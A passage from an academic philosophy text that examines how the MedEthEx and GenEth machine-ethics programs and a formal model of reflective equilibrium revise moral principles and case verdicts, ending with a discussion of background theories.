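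No rule over these three duties can now be both complete and consistent, because a rule that covers (+4, +4, −3) covers a negative example and a rule that doesn't misses a positive one. Adding clauses or switching to a different kind of learner can't help, since the program's records of the two patients are identical. The conflict can be resolved only by describing the patients differently or withdrawing one of the verdicts.

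GenEth, the Andersons' later program, takes the first way. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, reason that an action can't be right in one case and wrong in another that is ethically identical. If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the ethicist has not yet mentioned. One case may have a feature that the other lacks, which requires adding that feature, or both may share a feature to different degrees, which requires a wider range of scores.

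An ethicist might explain the conflicting verdicts on the two religious patients by noting that the second man's infection is contagious and that he lives with a newborn baby. MedEthEx cannot represent this, because its scores for nonmaleficence cover only harm to the patient. Adding a fourth duty to protect other people could remove the contradiction. On that duty, trying again to persuade the patient might score +2 and accepting his refusal −2 in the second case, while both score 0 in the first. Under the repaired rule, the doctor would challenge even a fully autonomous refusal if it endangers others, and accept it otherwise. This principle is sensible, and the conflict between the verdicts helped reveal it.

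### How GenEth builds its vocabulary

Unlike MedEthEx, which began with a fixed list of duties, GenEth begins with none, and the ethicist supplies the features of each case as she enters it. A feature is something an action involves to some degree, such as harm or respect for autonomy. The program infers from her verdict whether the duty is to maximise or minimise the feature. If the feature is present in the action she prefers, the duty is to maximise it. Anderson and Anderson explain in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (2015) that they left the features open to minimise bias.

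A car that can take control from its driver illustrates the system. The table lists the six cases in this example and their duty differentials for collision prevention, staying in lane, respect for the driver's autonomy, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm to people.

| Case | Verdict | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
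| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to get a passenger to hospital | Leave control | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| 4. Hay bale ahead, another vehicle close behind, driver starts to brake | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit without excuse | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

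After case 1, the rule is that the autonomy differential must be at least −1, so the car should leave the driver alone. Case 2 conflicts with this rule, so GenEth repairs it by adding a minimum for lane-keeping to the existing clause and creating a new clause under which an action is preferable if it keeps the car in its lane better. Case 3 introduces speed and harm as features but fits the existing rule.

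Case 4 widens two of the ranges. Until then, scores for collision prevention and for harm ran from −1 to +1. The ethicist decides that this case needs −2 to +2 for both, so the possible differentials now run from −4 to +4. The rule grows to three clauses, and after all six cases it has five. Under the final rule one action is preferable to another if at least one of these conditions holds:

- It is better at staying in lane.
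- It is better at preventing a collision.
- It is better at preventing harm.
- It is better at keeping to the speed limit, and no worse at preventing harm.
- It is no worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed or harm.

"Better" means a differential of at least 1, and "no worse" means a differential of at least −1, so a disadvantage of 1 still counts as no worse.

Case 4 is the published example of widening the scale, but no contradiction required the change. On the old scale, the case would have had the same differentials as case 6, and both have the same verdict. The ethicist widened the scale because she thought the crash deserved a more extreme score. Her scores are rather odd, because the harm in the hay-bale case rates 2 while hitting a person in the road rates only 1. This makes no difference to the final rule, where any positive differential in harm is enough, but it could matter if a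 clause depended on how severe the harm was.

Speeding is a better example of a contradiction that a wider range of scores would resolve. Suppose an ethicist thinks the car should take over from a driver who is far above the limit but not from one who is slightly above it. If the only scores for speed are −1, 0 and +1, the two drivers have the same profile but opposite verdicts. Allowing scores of −2 and +2 separates them, and the program can then learn how much speeding is too much. Case 6 could similarly have required a new feature. Without a feature for harm, it has the same profile as case 1, because the only recorded difference between the actions in each case is that taking control shows less respect for autonomy.

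GenEth also helps the ethicist in these situations by detecting the clash. People often judge similar cases differently without noticing, particularly if weeks have passed between the judgments. A program that compares each new case with all the earlier ones will find every pair that has the same description in its vocabulary.

### Fit without the right reason

A rule can fit every verdict and still give the wrong reason for it. After GenEth has processed only the first four driving cases, its clause for the hay bale case includes only collision prevention. The differential in that case is 1 for collisions and 4 for harm to people. An ethicist would presumably say that the car should take control because the driver might otherwise be badly hurt. Anderson and Anderson count it as a strength of ILP that a system can cite the relevant clause to explain what it does, but citing this clause would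 leave out harm to the driver, the most important consideration.

The final rule also gives no usable answer in some ordinary conflicts. Suppose the car could avoid another vehicle only by swerving out of its lane. Taking control is preferable under one clause because it better prevents a collision, but leaving the driver in control is preferable under another because it better keeps the car in its lane. The rule is consistent in the technical sense, since it covers none of the six negative examples, but it makes both actions preferable. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that so few cases can't cover all the interactions between duties. If an ethicist added the swerve case with a verdict in favour of taking control, GenEth could repair the rule without any new feature, by adding a minimum for collision prevention to the clauses that favoured staying in lane.

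The programs also do poorly on Rawls's requirement that principles be few. MedEthEx has four clauses for four training cases, and GenEth's driving rule has five for six. In MedEthEx's defence, its clauses fit into one short sentence and cover every refusal of the kind it deals with. GenEth's driving rule is harder to defend. Its five features allow 18,225 combinations of differentials, and although many of these could never occur on a road, six cases can settle few of the rest.

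### Adding features until everything fits

The more serious problem is that GenEth's way of resolving contradictions can make almost any set of verdicts consistent, however badly the ethicist arrived at them. Real cases always differ in countless ways, so she can find a feature to add whenever two verdicts clash. In the extreme, she could give each case its own feature and end up with one clause per case. The rule would be complete and consistent, but it would only restate the original verdicts. So the fact that a rule of this kind fits the verdicts is weak evidence that they are right.

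The woman who cancelled on her colleague could have used this repair. She considered exempting promises to people with other helpers, which in GenEth's terms adds a new feature and would have restored consistency immediately. She rejected the exemption because it looked like an excuse, a reason unrelated to whether the rule fits the cases.

GenEth's representation excludes some spurious features because it stores only the difference between two actions, so a fact that holds whichever action the agent chooses drops out. "The patient is a banker" can't explain why a doctor should accept one refusal and challenge another, since he is a banker either way. But an ethicist who is too deferential to bankers could easily get around this by entering "respect for professional standing" as a feature, since accepting the refusal shows that respect and trying again doesn't. GenEth would then infer a duty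 to maximise it, and that duty would justify the verdict she had reached out of prejudice.

Hooker and Kim saw that wider ranges raise the same worry. In their example, an innocent manager goes to prison for the benefit of ten thousand others. They argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to get the right answer, but only at −2 if a single shareholder stood to benefit. As it stands, this objection fails because it assumes that the scores are added together. MedEthEx's first clause protects a fully autonomous refusal, scored at only +2, whatever harm follows. But Hooker and Kim are right to be suspicious of a scale that the ethicist can widen after she knows which verdict she wants. Unless she can say what makes one violation worse than another, the new score merely records that she judged the two cases differently.

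In *Towards Moral Machines*, an interview published by Anderson, Anderson and colleagues (2021), Michael Anderson says that the number of ethically relevant features is probably not infinite. Utilitarians might even say that there is only one, net good, but he thinks that more features may help show the reasoning behind a decision. A finite list would limit which features a repair could add only if people could tell what was on it. A convinced utilitarian could, so if she judged two cases differently when they had the same effect on net good, she would know that one of her verdicts was wrong. GenEth has no such list, and the openness that the Andersons adopted to avoid bias leaves it no grounds for refusing a feature.

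### What is left to the ethicist

The best reply on the Andersons' behalf is that GenEth is built for dialogue with an expert ethicist. She is supposed to name a difference that really matters, and a serious ethicist won't enter "respect for professional standing" just to clear a warning. Naming the difference also commits her, because the feature becomes a duty that can affect later cases. GenEth displays the current principle in ordinary language as she works, so an ethicist who adds a duty to protect other people will see that it requires doctors to challenge devout patients with contagious diseases, and can ask herself whether she believes that.

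She can also test the new feature on cases that played no part in suggesting it. The harm feature entered the driving example with the trip to the hospital, where it counted in favour of leaving the driver alone. It then helped to explain why the car should take control when the driver is about to hit someone, which gives some reason to think it is more than a patch for one verdict. A feature that only separates the two cases it was invented for has no such support. GenEth can suggest what sort of case might refine the principle further, which makes such tests easier, but it does not require them before accepting a feature.

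Anderson and Anderson also hope the dialogue will show whether ethicists who disagree see different features in a case, assign different degrees to the same features, or give the features different importance. Knowing this would be valuable even if the ethicists still disagreed.

But the program can detect a conflict only when two case descriptions coincide, not when a verdict conflicts with a more general belief the ethicist holds. Dyoub and colleagues, for example, wanted to teach a chatbot, among other things, that a sales assistant should not manipulate customers by stirring up fear or sadness. Their program revises its rule with each new example. After one unethical answer, a sales claim with no evidence behind it, the rule was that every answer is unethical. An acceptable answer then narrowed this to answers without supporting evidence. A later example exploited the customer's emotions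 without spreading a false belief, and the trainer labelled it "not unethical". The revised rule classed answers as unethical if they lacked evidence or spread false beliefs, but left out exploiting emotions. Perhaps the label referred only to a harmless emotional appeal. If not, the rule had lost one of the convictions its builders set out to teach, even though every step of the revision was correct.

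GenEth also lets the ethicist edit or delete a case. Its method for handling contradictions starts from the condition that both verdicts are correct. If she looks for a relevant difference between the cases and finds none, she ought to conclude that one verdict is wrong and change it, but the program neither recommends this nor helps her decide which verdict to give up. It will produce the same rule whether she deletes a case because she has realised that she was biased or because its clause looked awkward on the screen.

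## Letting a principle overturn a case judgment

If an ethicist deletes a case from GenEth because the induced principle has led her to think she judged it wrongly, she has changed her mind about the case. Rawls made this kind of revision part of his definition of reflective equilibrium, but the induction systems leave it out.

In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls moral philosophy "Socratic" because people may want to change their considered judgments once they see the principles behind them, "even though these principles are a perfect fit". The revised edition omits this passage, as Eggleston (2010) notes in *Practical Equilibrium*. Rawls goes on to contrast ethics with physics. An astronomer who has an accurate but unappealing account of the planets' motions cannot change those motions to suit a more attractive theory, but a person can change her judgments. An ILP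 program treats its training verdicts much like the planets' motions, as data for a theory to fit.

Eggleston gives two reasons why someone might revise an intuition to suit a theory. The first is that people's judgments contain irregularities and distortions, so a person who finds an appealing principle may suspect that the few judgments it contradicts are distorted. The second is that the principle's appeal can be reason enough by itself. He cites the perfect-fit passage for the second reason, though the passage seems to support a stronger claim than his. Eggleston writes about a *conflicting* theory or principle, and a principle that fits perfectly doesn't conflict with any of the judgments.

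Ross, whose idea of prima facie duties the Andersons use, rejected this kind of revision. In a passage that Eggleston quotes, Ross calls it absurd to ask people to give up, because of a theory, their "actual apprehension of what is right and what is wrong". He compares this to asking them to disown their experience of beauty because a theory says that only certain things can be beautiful. Ross thought that ordinary people's main moral convictions are knowledge from the start, and that philosophers should test theories against them. A program that never changes its training verdicts is therefore quite faithful to Ross. But the Andersons took their method from Rawls, who disagrees with Ross on this question.

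### What the 1951 paper already allows

The fourth test in Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* is that a principle can still seem reasonable when it conflicts with some considered judgments. Rawls illustrates it with the rule that nobody should morally condemn a man for characteristics he would have had even if he had chosen otherwise. Competent people often break this rule when they judge someone's character. When someone points out the conflict, they frequently decide that the rule is right and their blame was wrong.

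Without further conditions, this test would let anyone save a favourite principle by declaring every counterexample a mistake. Rawls therefore requires the principle to pass the other three tests as well. He considers a convincing explanation of the mistake, such as a false belief about the facts or a narrow bias, desirable but not essential. He reasons that the considered judgments of competent judges are the best available record of people's sense of right and wrong but may still contain confusions, and that comparing the judgments with well-tested principles is the best way to find those confusions.

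Rawls seems to say the opposite elsewhere in the same paper, where he writes that the only way to show that an explication is unsatisfactory is to find considered judgments on which it gives no verdict or the wrong one. Taken alone, this would make every conflict count against the principles. But he later adds that a fully successful explication must cover all considered judgments *in view of the explication itself*. If the judges withdraw a verdict after seeing the principles, that verdict no longer counts against the principles.

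In 1971, Rawls added the idea that a principle might also lead us to revise the case judgments it is meant to fit. The Andersons' programs don't meet even the requirement in his 1951 paper, which did not include that idea.

### When nothing fails to fit

The induction systems stop revising once a rule fits every example, even if the rule and the verdicts are bad. Letting them change verdicts as well as rules would not help if they still made changes only when a rule and a verdict conflicted.

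Suppose the woman with the gutters gives a program all her verdicts about promises, and it finds a short rule that fits every one. Under the rule, she must keep a promise if the other person would make a fuss about her breaking it. Her parents would, and the colleague with the boxes would not. The rule is complete and consistent, but reading it makes her ashamed, so she reviews her verdicts about her quieter friends and changes several. None of those verdicts conflicted with the rule, so a program looking for conflicts would have found nothing to revise.

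Arguably, she did face a mismatch between the rule and her general conviction that what she owes people doesn't depend on how loudly they complain. If she had entered that conviction beforehand, a program that accepted general judgments could have detected the conflict. But she may never have thought about the matter until she saw the rule. To detect such a conflict, a procedure would have to show her each principle, ask what she thinks of it even when it fits all her case judgments, and count her answer as a new judgment. GenEth does show the ethicist its principle, but if she objects to it, she can record this only by changing the cases.

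### A model that revises in both directions

*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) presents a formal model in which judgments can change as well as principles. It aims to answer critics who suspected that reflective equilibrium was only a set of appealing metaphors that nobody could spell out consistently.

The model begins with a fixed list of sentences about a topic, their negations, and the valid arguments that connect them. An agent's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. They can't include both a sentence and its negation, but they can contain contradictions she would find only by following the arguments. A theory is a consistent set of sentences from the same list, and these sentences are its principles. The theory's content is everything that follows from its principles.

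Beisbart and colleagues illustrate the model with seven uninterpreted sentences, s1 to s7. The medical reading below fits the sentences' logical structure and makes the example easier to follow.

| Sentence | Medical reading |
|---|---|
| s1 | Accept every refusal by a competent patient |
| s2 | Always do what is best for the patient's health |
| s3 | Accept a refusal of treatment that would make no difference to health |
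| s4 | Accept a refusal of a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds |
| s5 | Accept a refusal of treatment that would do more harm than good |
| s6 | Challenge a refusal of life-saving surgery that comes from fear |
| s7 | Offer the most effective drug first |

Here s1 implies s3, s4, s5 and the negation of s6, written ¬s6. s2 implies s5, s6, s7 and ¬s4. So s1 and s2 can't both be true.

The model scores a combination of theory and commitments by three standards:

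- **Account** = 1 − (D/N)², where N is the number of sentences without their negations (7 here). D adds 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply. It adds 0.3 for each sentence in the theory's content on which the agent has no view.
- **Systematicity** = 1 − ((p − 1)/c)², where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences in the theory's content. A theory with a single principle always scores 1, and an empty theory scores 0.
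- **Faithfulness** = 1 − (E/N)², where E is the number of initial commitments that the agent has dropped or reversed. New commitments cost nothing.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = αA × account + αS × systematicity + αF × faithfulness

The three weights add up to 1. Because the formulas square the penalties, a first misfit costs little and each further one costs more.

The agent starts with her initial commitments and looks for the theory that gives the highest Z. She then keeps that theory fixed and looks for the commitments that give the highest Z. She repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. When options tie for the highest Z, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks at random.

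Each commitment step compares every possible set of commitments. Seven sentences, each accepted, denied or left open, give 3⁷ = 2,187 sets. This supports the Andersons' view that a computer can handle work that would overwhelm a person, although people presumably don't revise everything at once. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that a more realistic version could allow only one commitment to change at each step.

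MedEthEx does something like the theory step but has no commitment step, so it never changes a verdict to fit its principles. In the model's terms, this amounts to giving faithfulness so much weight that no gain on the other criteria could justify changing a verdict.

### A commitment gives way

In example B, the agent starts with s2, s3, s4 and s5. On the medical reading, she is a doctor who believes that she should always do what is best for a patient's health, but also that she should accept the religious patient's refusal. These commitments contradict each other. The weights are 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

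She first chooses a theory, keeping her commitments unchanged. Adopting s1 alone gives a Z of 0.982, compared with 0.963 for s2 and s3 together and 0.940 for s2 alone. She therefore adopts s1, which contradicts s2 but implies her other three commitments by itself.

Next she reconsiders her commitments with s1 as the theory. The content of s1 is s1 itself, ¬s2, s3, s4, s5 and ¬s6. If she changes nothing, D is 1.6, made up of 1 for the contradiction over s2 and 0.3 each for s1 and ¬s6, which she has not yet accepted. Account is then 1 − (1.6/7)² = 0.9478, and Z is 0.35 × 0.9478 + 0.55 + 0.10 = 0.9817. The table compares this with three alternatives. Systematicity is 1 in every row.

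| Commitments | Account | Faithfulness | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the initial four unchanged | 0.9478 | 1 | 0.9817 |
| Add s1 and ¬s6, keep s2 | 0.9796 | 1 | 0.9929 |
| Add s1 and ¬s6, drop s2 and take no view on it | 0.9982 | 0.9796 | 0.9973 |
| Add s1 and ¬s6, replace s2 with ¬s2 | 1 | 0.9796 | 0.9980 |

She does best by rejecting s2. The theory and her commitments now match exactly, and further steps change nothing.

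With s1 fixed, the penalty is αA/49 for keeping s2 and αF/49 for replacing it, so she should give it up if account has more weight than faithfulness and keep it if faithfulness has more. At weights of 0.20 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.25 for faithfulness, she would keep s2 indefinitely alongside a theory that contradicts it. Beisbart and colleagues would not call that outcome a reflective equilibrium, because they also require the theory and the commitments to be consistent with each other.

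The model treats all sentences alike, but s2 implies four others and is more naturally read as a general conviction than as a case judgment. The model also doesn't explain how the doctor came to be mistaken about s2. She gives it up because s1 organises her other commitments better, whereas Rawls hoped to explain such mistakes by a factual error or a bias.

She might also have been much surer of s2 than of the rest. The published model gives all commitments equal weight, although Beisbart and colleagues say different weights would be easy to add. Adding them could change the outcome. If every penalty involving s2 counted double, she would first adopt s2 and s3 as her theory and then simplify it to s2 alone. She would end up reversing her verdict on the religious patient and dropping s3.

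### Revision after a perfect fit

Example C is closer to a principle overturning case judgments. The doctor starts with s3, s4, s5, s6 and s7, which are consistent, and none of them implies another. On the medical reading, she has five specific views and no general theory. With the same weights as before, she goes through these steps:

| Step | Theory | Commitments | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose a theory | s2, s3 | s3, s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9705 |
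| 2. Revise commitments | s2, s3 | ¬s1, s2, s3, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9867 |
| 3. Revise the theory | s2 | ¬s1, s2, s3, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9908 |
| 4. Revise commitments | s2 | ¬s1, s2, ¬s4, s5, s6, s7 | 0.9918 |

In step 2 she reverses her view of the religious patient. The theory and her commitments then fit perfectly, but in step 3 she removes s3 from the theory, because having one principle instead of two raises Z by 0.0112 and the resulting misfit lowers it by only 0.0071. In step 4 she drops s3 as a commitment too, which regains the 0.0071 and loses 0.0061 in faithfulness.

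The model can therefore revise a judgment after a perfect fit, which the induction systems can't do. But it does so only for simplicity. The doctor loses the view that she should accept a refusal of treatment that makes no difference to health, although this view seems harmless and the theory doesn't contradict it. She would have kept it if the weights had been 0.12 for faithfulness and 0.53 for systematicity.

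The outcome also depends partly on chance. In step 1, the theory made up of s1 and s7 ties with the one made up of s2 and s3, so the model picks between them at random. If it had picked s1 and s7, the doctor would have ended up accepting every refusal, including the frightened patient's. A person who noticed that her reasons were evenly balanced would probably look for another reason before overturning either verdict. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether it would be better to follow both branches than to settle ties by chance.

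Rawls instead had in mind further reflection prompted by knowing what one's principles are. A doctor's initial commitments might be exactly the content of one principle, that the wishes of rich patients count for more. She would score 1 on account, systematicity and faithfulness, so Z would be 1 whatever the weights, and no revision could improve it. The perfect-fit passage applies to precisely this doctor. The model could help her only if she already accepted some sentence at odds with the principle, or if the modeller added a background theory that ruled the principle out.

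### Who sets the weights

Beisbart and colleagues think it has been premature to debate whether reflective equilibrium only reshuffles prejudices, because how conservative the method is depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. That seems right about their model, but it leaves open who should choose the weights and on what grounds.

They consider three answers: particular weights might be part of what reflective equilibrium is, the weights might depend on the topic, or each agent might choose her own. Leaving the choice to the agent would let the model describe many more ways people actually change their minds, but the method would then give little specific advice and could look arbitrary. In example B, an agent who wanted to keep s2 could raise the weight on faithfulness. This is a bit like the ethicist who widens GenEth's scale after deciding which verdict she wants, but the weights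 are harder to adjust for the sake of one commitment because they apply to all of them at once.

### Ignoring a verdict and withdrawing it

Many rule learners have a noise setting that lets the builder decide how many training cases a rule may get wrong. This helps because real data contain mistakes, and a rule that fits them all usually does worse on new cases. The setting could also seem to provide what the Andersons' programs lack, since it allows a program to output a principle that contradicts one of the ethicist's verdicts.

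The four MedEthEx patients show what this would look like. If the program may get one of them wrong, it can replace its four clauses with three simpler ones, where Δn and Δa are again the differentials for nonmaleficence and autonomy:

1. Δa ≥ 3
2. Δn ≥ −1 and Δa ≥ −1
3. Δn ≥ 1 and Δa ≥ −2

Under this rule, a doctor should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to harm. Beneficence is no longer a factor. The rule matches the ethicists' judgments about three of the patients, but it requires the doctor to accept the refusal of the man with the facial growth. Some people would prefer this rule, especially if they doubt that his resignation is a symptom of depression.

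But the ethicist hasn't changed her mind about him. Her verdict is still in the training data, unchanged, and the program's rule fails to match it. Suppose she later enters two more patients like him and judges them the same way. The rule now makes three errors instead of one, and the program may well restore the duty of beneficence. If the simpler principle had persuaded her to withdraw her verdict on the first man, she would have judged the other two differently as well, and the rule would have stood.

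A noise-tolerant program also cannot distinguish a prejudice from an insight, because it ignores whichever verdicts would complicate the rule most. Some of those verdicts may be mistakes, but others may protect a rare kind of patient.

In the formal model's example B, keeping s2 alongside s1 is a tolerated miss, with a Z of 0.993, and replacing s2 with its negation is a withdrawal, with a Z of 0.998. Withdrawal scores higher here because a tolerated miss lowers the score for as long as the agent keeps the commitment.

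Inoue, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *Reflective equilibrium in practice and model selection*, propose a statistical method that can favour a theory even if it doesn't fit every judgment. They ran a survey experiment on two theories of distributive justice: prioritarianism, on which benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, and sufficientarianism, on which what matters is that everyone has enough. They compared the theories using the Akaike Information Criterion (AIC = 2k − 2 ln L), where k is the number of adjustable parameters in a statistical model and L is the highest probability the model can give to the observed answers. A lower AIC is better, so a model with more parameters scores better only if its improved fit outweighs the increase in 2k.

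Inoue and colleagues argue that surveys and AIC can together satisfy the epistemic standards implicit in reflective equilibrium. AIC provides a disciplined way to weigh fit against simplicity, which GenEth lacks. But if the theory with the best AIC score predicts some respondents' answers badly, those respondents have not withdrawn their judgments, and the AIC calculation gives them no reason to.

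A fairly simple addition would bring noise-tolerant programs closer to Rawls's reflective equilibrium. The program could show the ethicist its simpler principle, list the verdicts that conflict with it, and prompt her to review each one. If she agreed that she had been mistaken, she could change the label and record why. Otherwise, the program would have to fit her verdict. She would still make the decision, but a principle could now give her a reason to change her verdict.

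Eggleston thinks that people sometimes don't have to choose between an intuition and a theory that contradicts it. He proposes that a theory can be in harmony with an intuition either by implying it or by implying that it is good for the person to have it. For instance, utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person could be right in some circumstances, which most people find outrageous. A utilitarian could accept that the punishment would be right in those circumstances, but also think it is good for people to have this reaction, because those who have it generally do more good. She would then keep an intuition that is false according to her theory. A training label can't represent this attitude, because it records only whether an action is preferable, not whether it is good for someone to believe that it is.

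### What people give up

In *Concrete Over Abstract*, Schoenegger and Grodeck (2022) tested whether people revise their principles or their case judgments when the two conflict. In an online experiment on population ethics, which deals with how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, 543 participants said which of several general principles they endorsed and judged specific cases. When a judgment conflicted with a principle, they could give up the principle, revise the judgment, or leave the conflict unresolved.

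Participants were significantly more likely to give up the principle than the judgment, though some preferred to stay consistent with their principles. Schoenegger and Grodeck also varied whether the principles or the cases came first. Fewer people endorsed two versions of utilitarianism if they had already seen the cases, but order had no significant effect on endorsement of the other principles.

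This gives the Andersons some support, since a program that changes its principle to suit a verdict does what people most often did in the experiment. But population ethics may be unusually favourable to that result, because few people have thought about it before and it is easy to withdraw a principle one endorsed a few minutes ago. People who have tried for years to keep their promises might be less willing to revise the principle that they should. The experiment also doesn't show how often people ought to revise their principles.

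In other experiments, people changed their verdicts on cases. Barak-Corren, Tsay and colleagues (2016), in *If You're Going to Do Wrong, at Least Do It Right*, used cases much like Switch and Push, the runaway-boxcar cases that Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave to philosophers. People who consider the two separately usually approve of diverting the vehicle but not of pushing someone into its path. Philosophers often explain the difference by the principle that distinguishes means from side effects. Participants who considered the two problems together rejected this principle and turned to one that treats the cases alike.

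People who see both cases at once may never have formed the separate verdicts, so this isn't quite withdrawing them. Still, it suggests that putting cases side by side can change people's verdicts without anyone first stating a principle. MedEthEx and GenEth collect verdicts case by case, so showing the ethicist pairs of cases before fixing the labels might produce different training data and thus a different principle.

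### Changing a language model's verdicts

With language models, principles often override verdicts by design. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares the training that makes these models behave acceptably with the search for reflective equilibrium. It likens the text a model first learns from to a person's unrefined moral intuitions. Developers then repeatedly generate answers, criticise them and update the model, which the paper likens to the mutual adjustment of judgments and principles. They also look for conflicts by deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour (red teaming).

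When a model's answer conflicts with a written principle, developers usually train the model to answer differently. MedEthEx does the reverse. The paper adds that red teaming can also lead developers to revise the principles, for example by changing how they interpret a model's constitution, the document that sets out how it should behave. If developers could only retrain the model, their procedure would be as one-sided as the Andersons'.

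Betz and Richardson (2022) worked on contradictions among a language model's own beliefs. They trace these partly to a problem from the theory of voting, the discursive dilemma, in which combining the consistent views of several people produces an inconsistent set. Suppose three ethicists agree that a doctor should try again to persuade a patient exactly when his refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lead to harm. They disagree about one patient:

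| | Not fully autonomous? | Harm at stake? | Try again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ethicist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second ethicist | Yes | No | No |
| Third ethicist | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each ethicist is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict the principle all three accept. A program trained on the majority's labels would learn a contradiction that none of the ethicists holds.

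Betz and Richardson's remedy is a form of self-training inspired by reflective equilibrium. They report that it reduces logical incoherence in the model's beliefs, corrects its general over- or underconfidence, and eventually lets it settle on a better set of beliefs. The training changes the beliefs themselves, so it is closer to withdrawing a case judgment than to keeping the judgment and accepting that a principle doesn't fit it.

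But coherence alone doesn't determine which belief should change. In the ethicists' case, the shared principle could overturn the majority's verdict, so that the doctor tries again. The majority's answers would be equally consistent if they kept their verdict and said instead that no harm was at stake. But whether the patient will come to harm depends on his illness, and someone would have to examine him to find out.

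## Bringing in background theories

The doctor could settle whether the patient will come to harm by examining him, because what she finds doesn't depend on anyone's verdict about what she should do. Norman Daniels wanted background theories to give moral principles similar outside support. On his account, a person in wide reflective equilibrium has made three sets of beliefs cohere: her considered judgments, the principles that fit them, and the background theories that make some principles more credible than others. She can revise beliefs in any of the three.

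Rawls's argument about the veil of ignorance shows how a background theory can affect a principle. Suppose a society with two groups of equal size must choose between giving everyone a welfare of 10 and giving one group 4 and the other 20. The economist John Harsanyi assumed that people behind the veil have an equal chance of being anyone and choose whatever has the highest expected welfare. They would pick the unequal arrangement, which averages 12. Rawls's choosers protect the worst-off position, so they would pick the equal one. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman 2026) points out that hiding people's identities doesn't by itself give priority to the worst off. Two philosophers could start from the same case judgments and still be drawn to different principles because they hold different theories of rational choice.

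Rawls also relied on theories of what persons are, what role morality plays in society, and what makes a procedure fair. Daniels's earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that these theories themselves contain moral beliefs. Their support is therefore not a proof from neutral facts, and a critic can challenge them on moral grounds too.

### Support that goes round in a circle

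A background theory is no help if its only support is the judgment that already supports the principle. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example. Someone is convinced that nobody should be very badly off, so she accepts a sufficientarian principle of justice, which requires this. She then says that two background theories also support the principle. One is luck egalitarianism, the view that nobody should be badly off except through a genuine choice of their own. The other is hard determinism, the view that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply that nobody should be badly off, so the principle now seems to have much deeper foundations.

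But suppose she believes hard determinism only because she is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. Luck egalitarianism alone allows people to become very badly off through their own choices, so the two theories together give the principle no support beyond that conviction. If she had become a determinist by studying causation, they would have given it real support.

Daniels's independence constraint excludes the circular version by requiring background theories to favour a principle on grounds "to some degree independent" of its match with the relevant considered judgments. He compares this with how scientists tell laws from accidental generalisations. Every coin in someone's pocket may be silver, but no theory of coins or pockets explains why, so nobody expects the next coin to be silver too.

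D. W. Haslett objected that the constraint encourages people to hold back some of their judgments to use later in support of a background theory. Knight replied that this wouldn't work, because a judgment that supports the principle counts among the principle's judgments even if someone has held it back. The constraint also limits only what a judgment can *support*. A judgment that supports a theory of the person can still count against a principle of justice, so conflicts between the principles and the judgments reserved for background theories need not go unnoticed.

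Michael DePaul considered the constraint superfluous, since someone who made up her background theories to suit her moral judgments would not be following the method anyway. This seems to overlook unintentional circularity, since the determinist in the example might sincerely believe that she has separate reasons for her principle. DePaul also suggested that considering enough cases would eliminate accidental generalisations without background theories, and Margaret Holmgren proposed using both.

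More cases help, but MedEthEx has no new ones to learn from, since its rule already agrees with the ethicists on all 18 possible profiles. Suppose the ethicists' verdicts happened to match whatever would best protect a hospital from lawsuits. No further case described in the same terms could show whether the rule was about the patient's good or the hospital's. A theory of why autonomy and harm matter might help settle that question.

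### What MedEthEx takes for granted

MedEthEx contains a fair amount of moral theory, including Beauchamp and Childress's duties and Ross's idea that duties are prima facie. But its builders chose this theory before entering the first case, and nothing the program finds can change it. A utilitarian would object that respect for autonomy matters only because of its effects on people's welfare. The program can't test this objection because it has no way to compare its principle with one that lacks a separate duty of autonomy.

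In MedEthEx, what inductive logic programming calls "background knowledge" only defines the terms of the rules, such as what it means for one action to satisfy a duty better than another by at least a given amount. Despite the similar name, it is not a background theory in Daniels's sense, which would give a reason to believe one rule over another that fits the same cases.

MedEthEx's training cases left two profiles open, and only the program's preference for restricting few duties decided them. An argument that doctors have a stricter duty to prevent harm than to improve people's lives would have been a moral reason to choose the rule that the program chose.

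Research could also bear on the rule. Suppose psychologists found that people who have lived for years with a facial disfigurement are much happier than their doctors think. This would cast doubt on the verdict about the man with the growth, and therefore on the clause requiring doctors to challenge a refusal when a great benefit is at stake. MedEthEx could incorporate the finding only if the ethicist changed her scores or her verdict.

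Anderson and colleagues report that their principle supports Ross's view that preventing harm weighs more than doing good. But they made this comparison after the program had finished, so his theory had no influence on which principle it produced. Even if the cases do bear Ross out, the agreement would not be very independent support, since he relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger. To use his view as a background theory, they would have needed to ask what supports it apart from verdicts like their ethicists', and to let the answer count for or against the principle while they were still choosing it.

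### Fixed theories in the formal model

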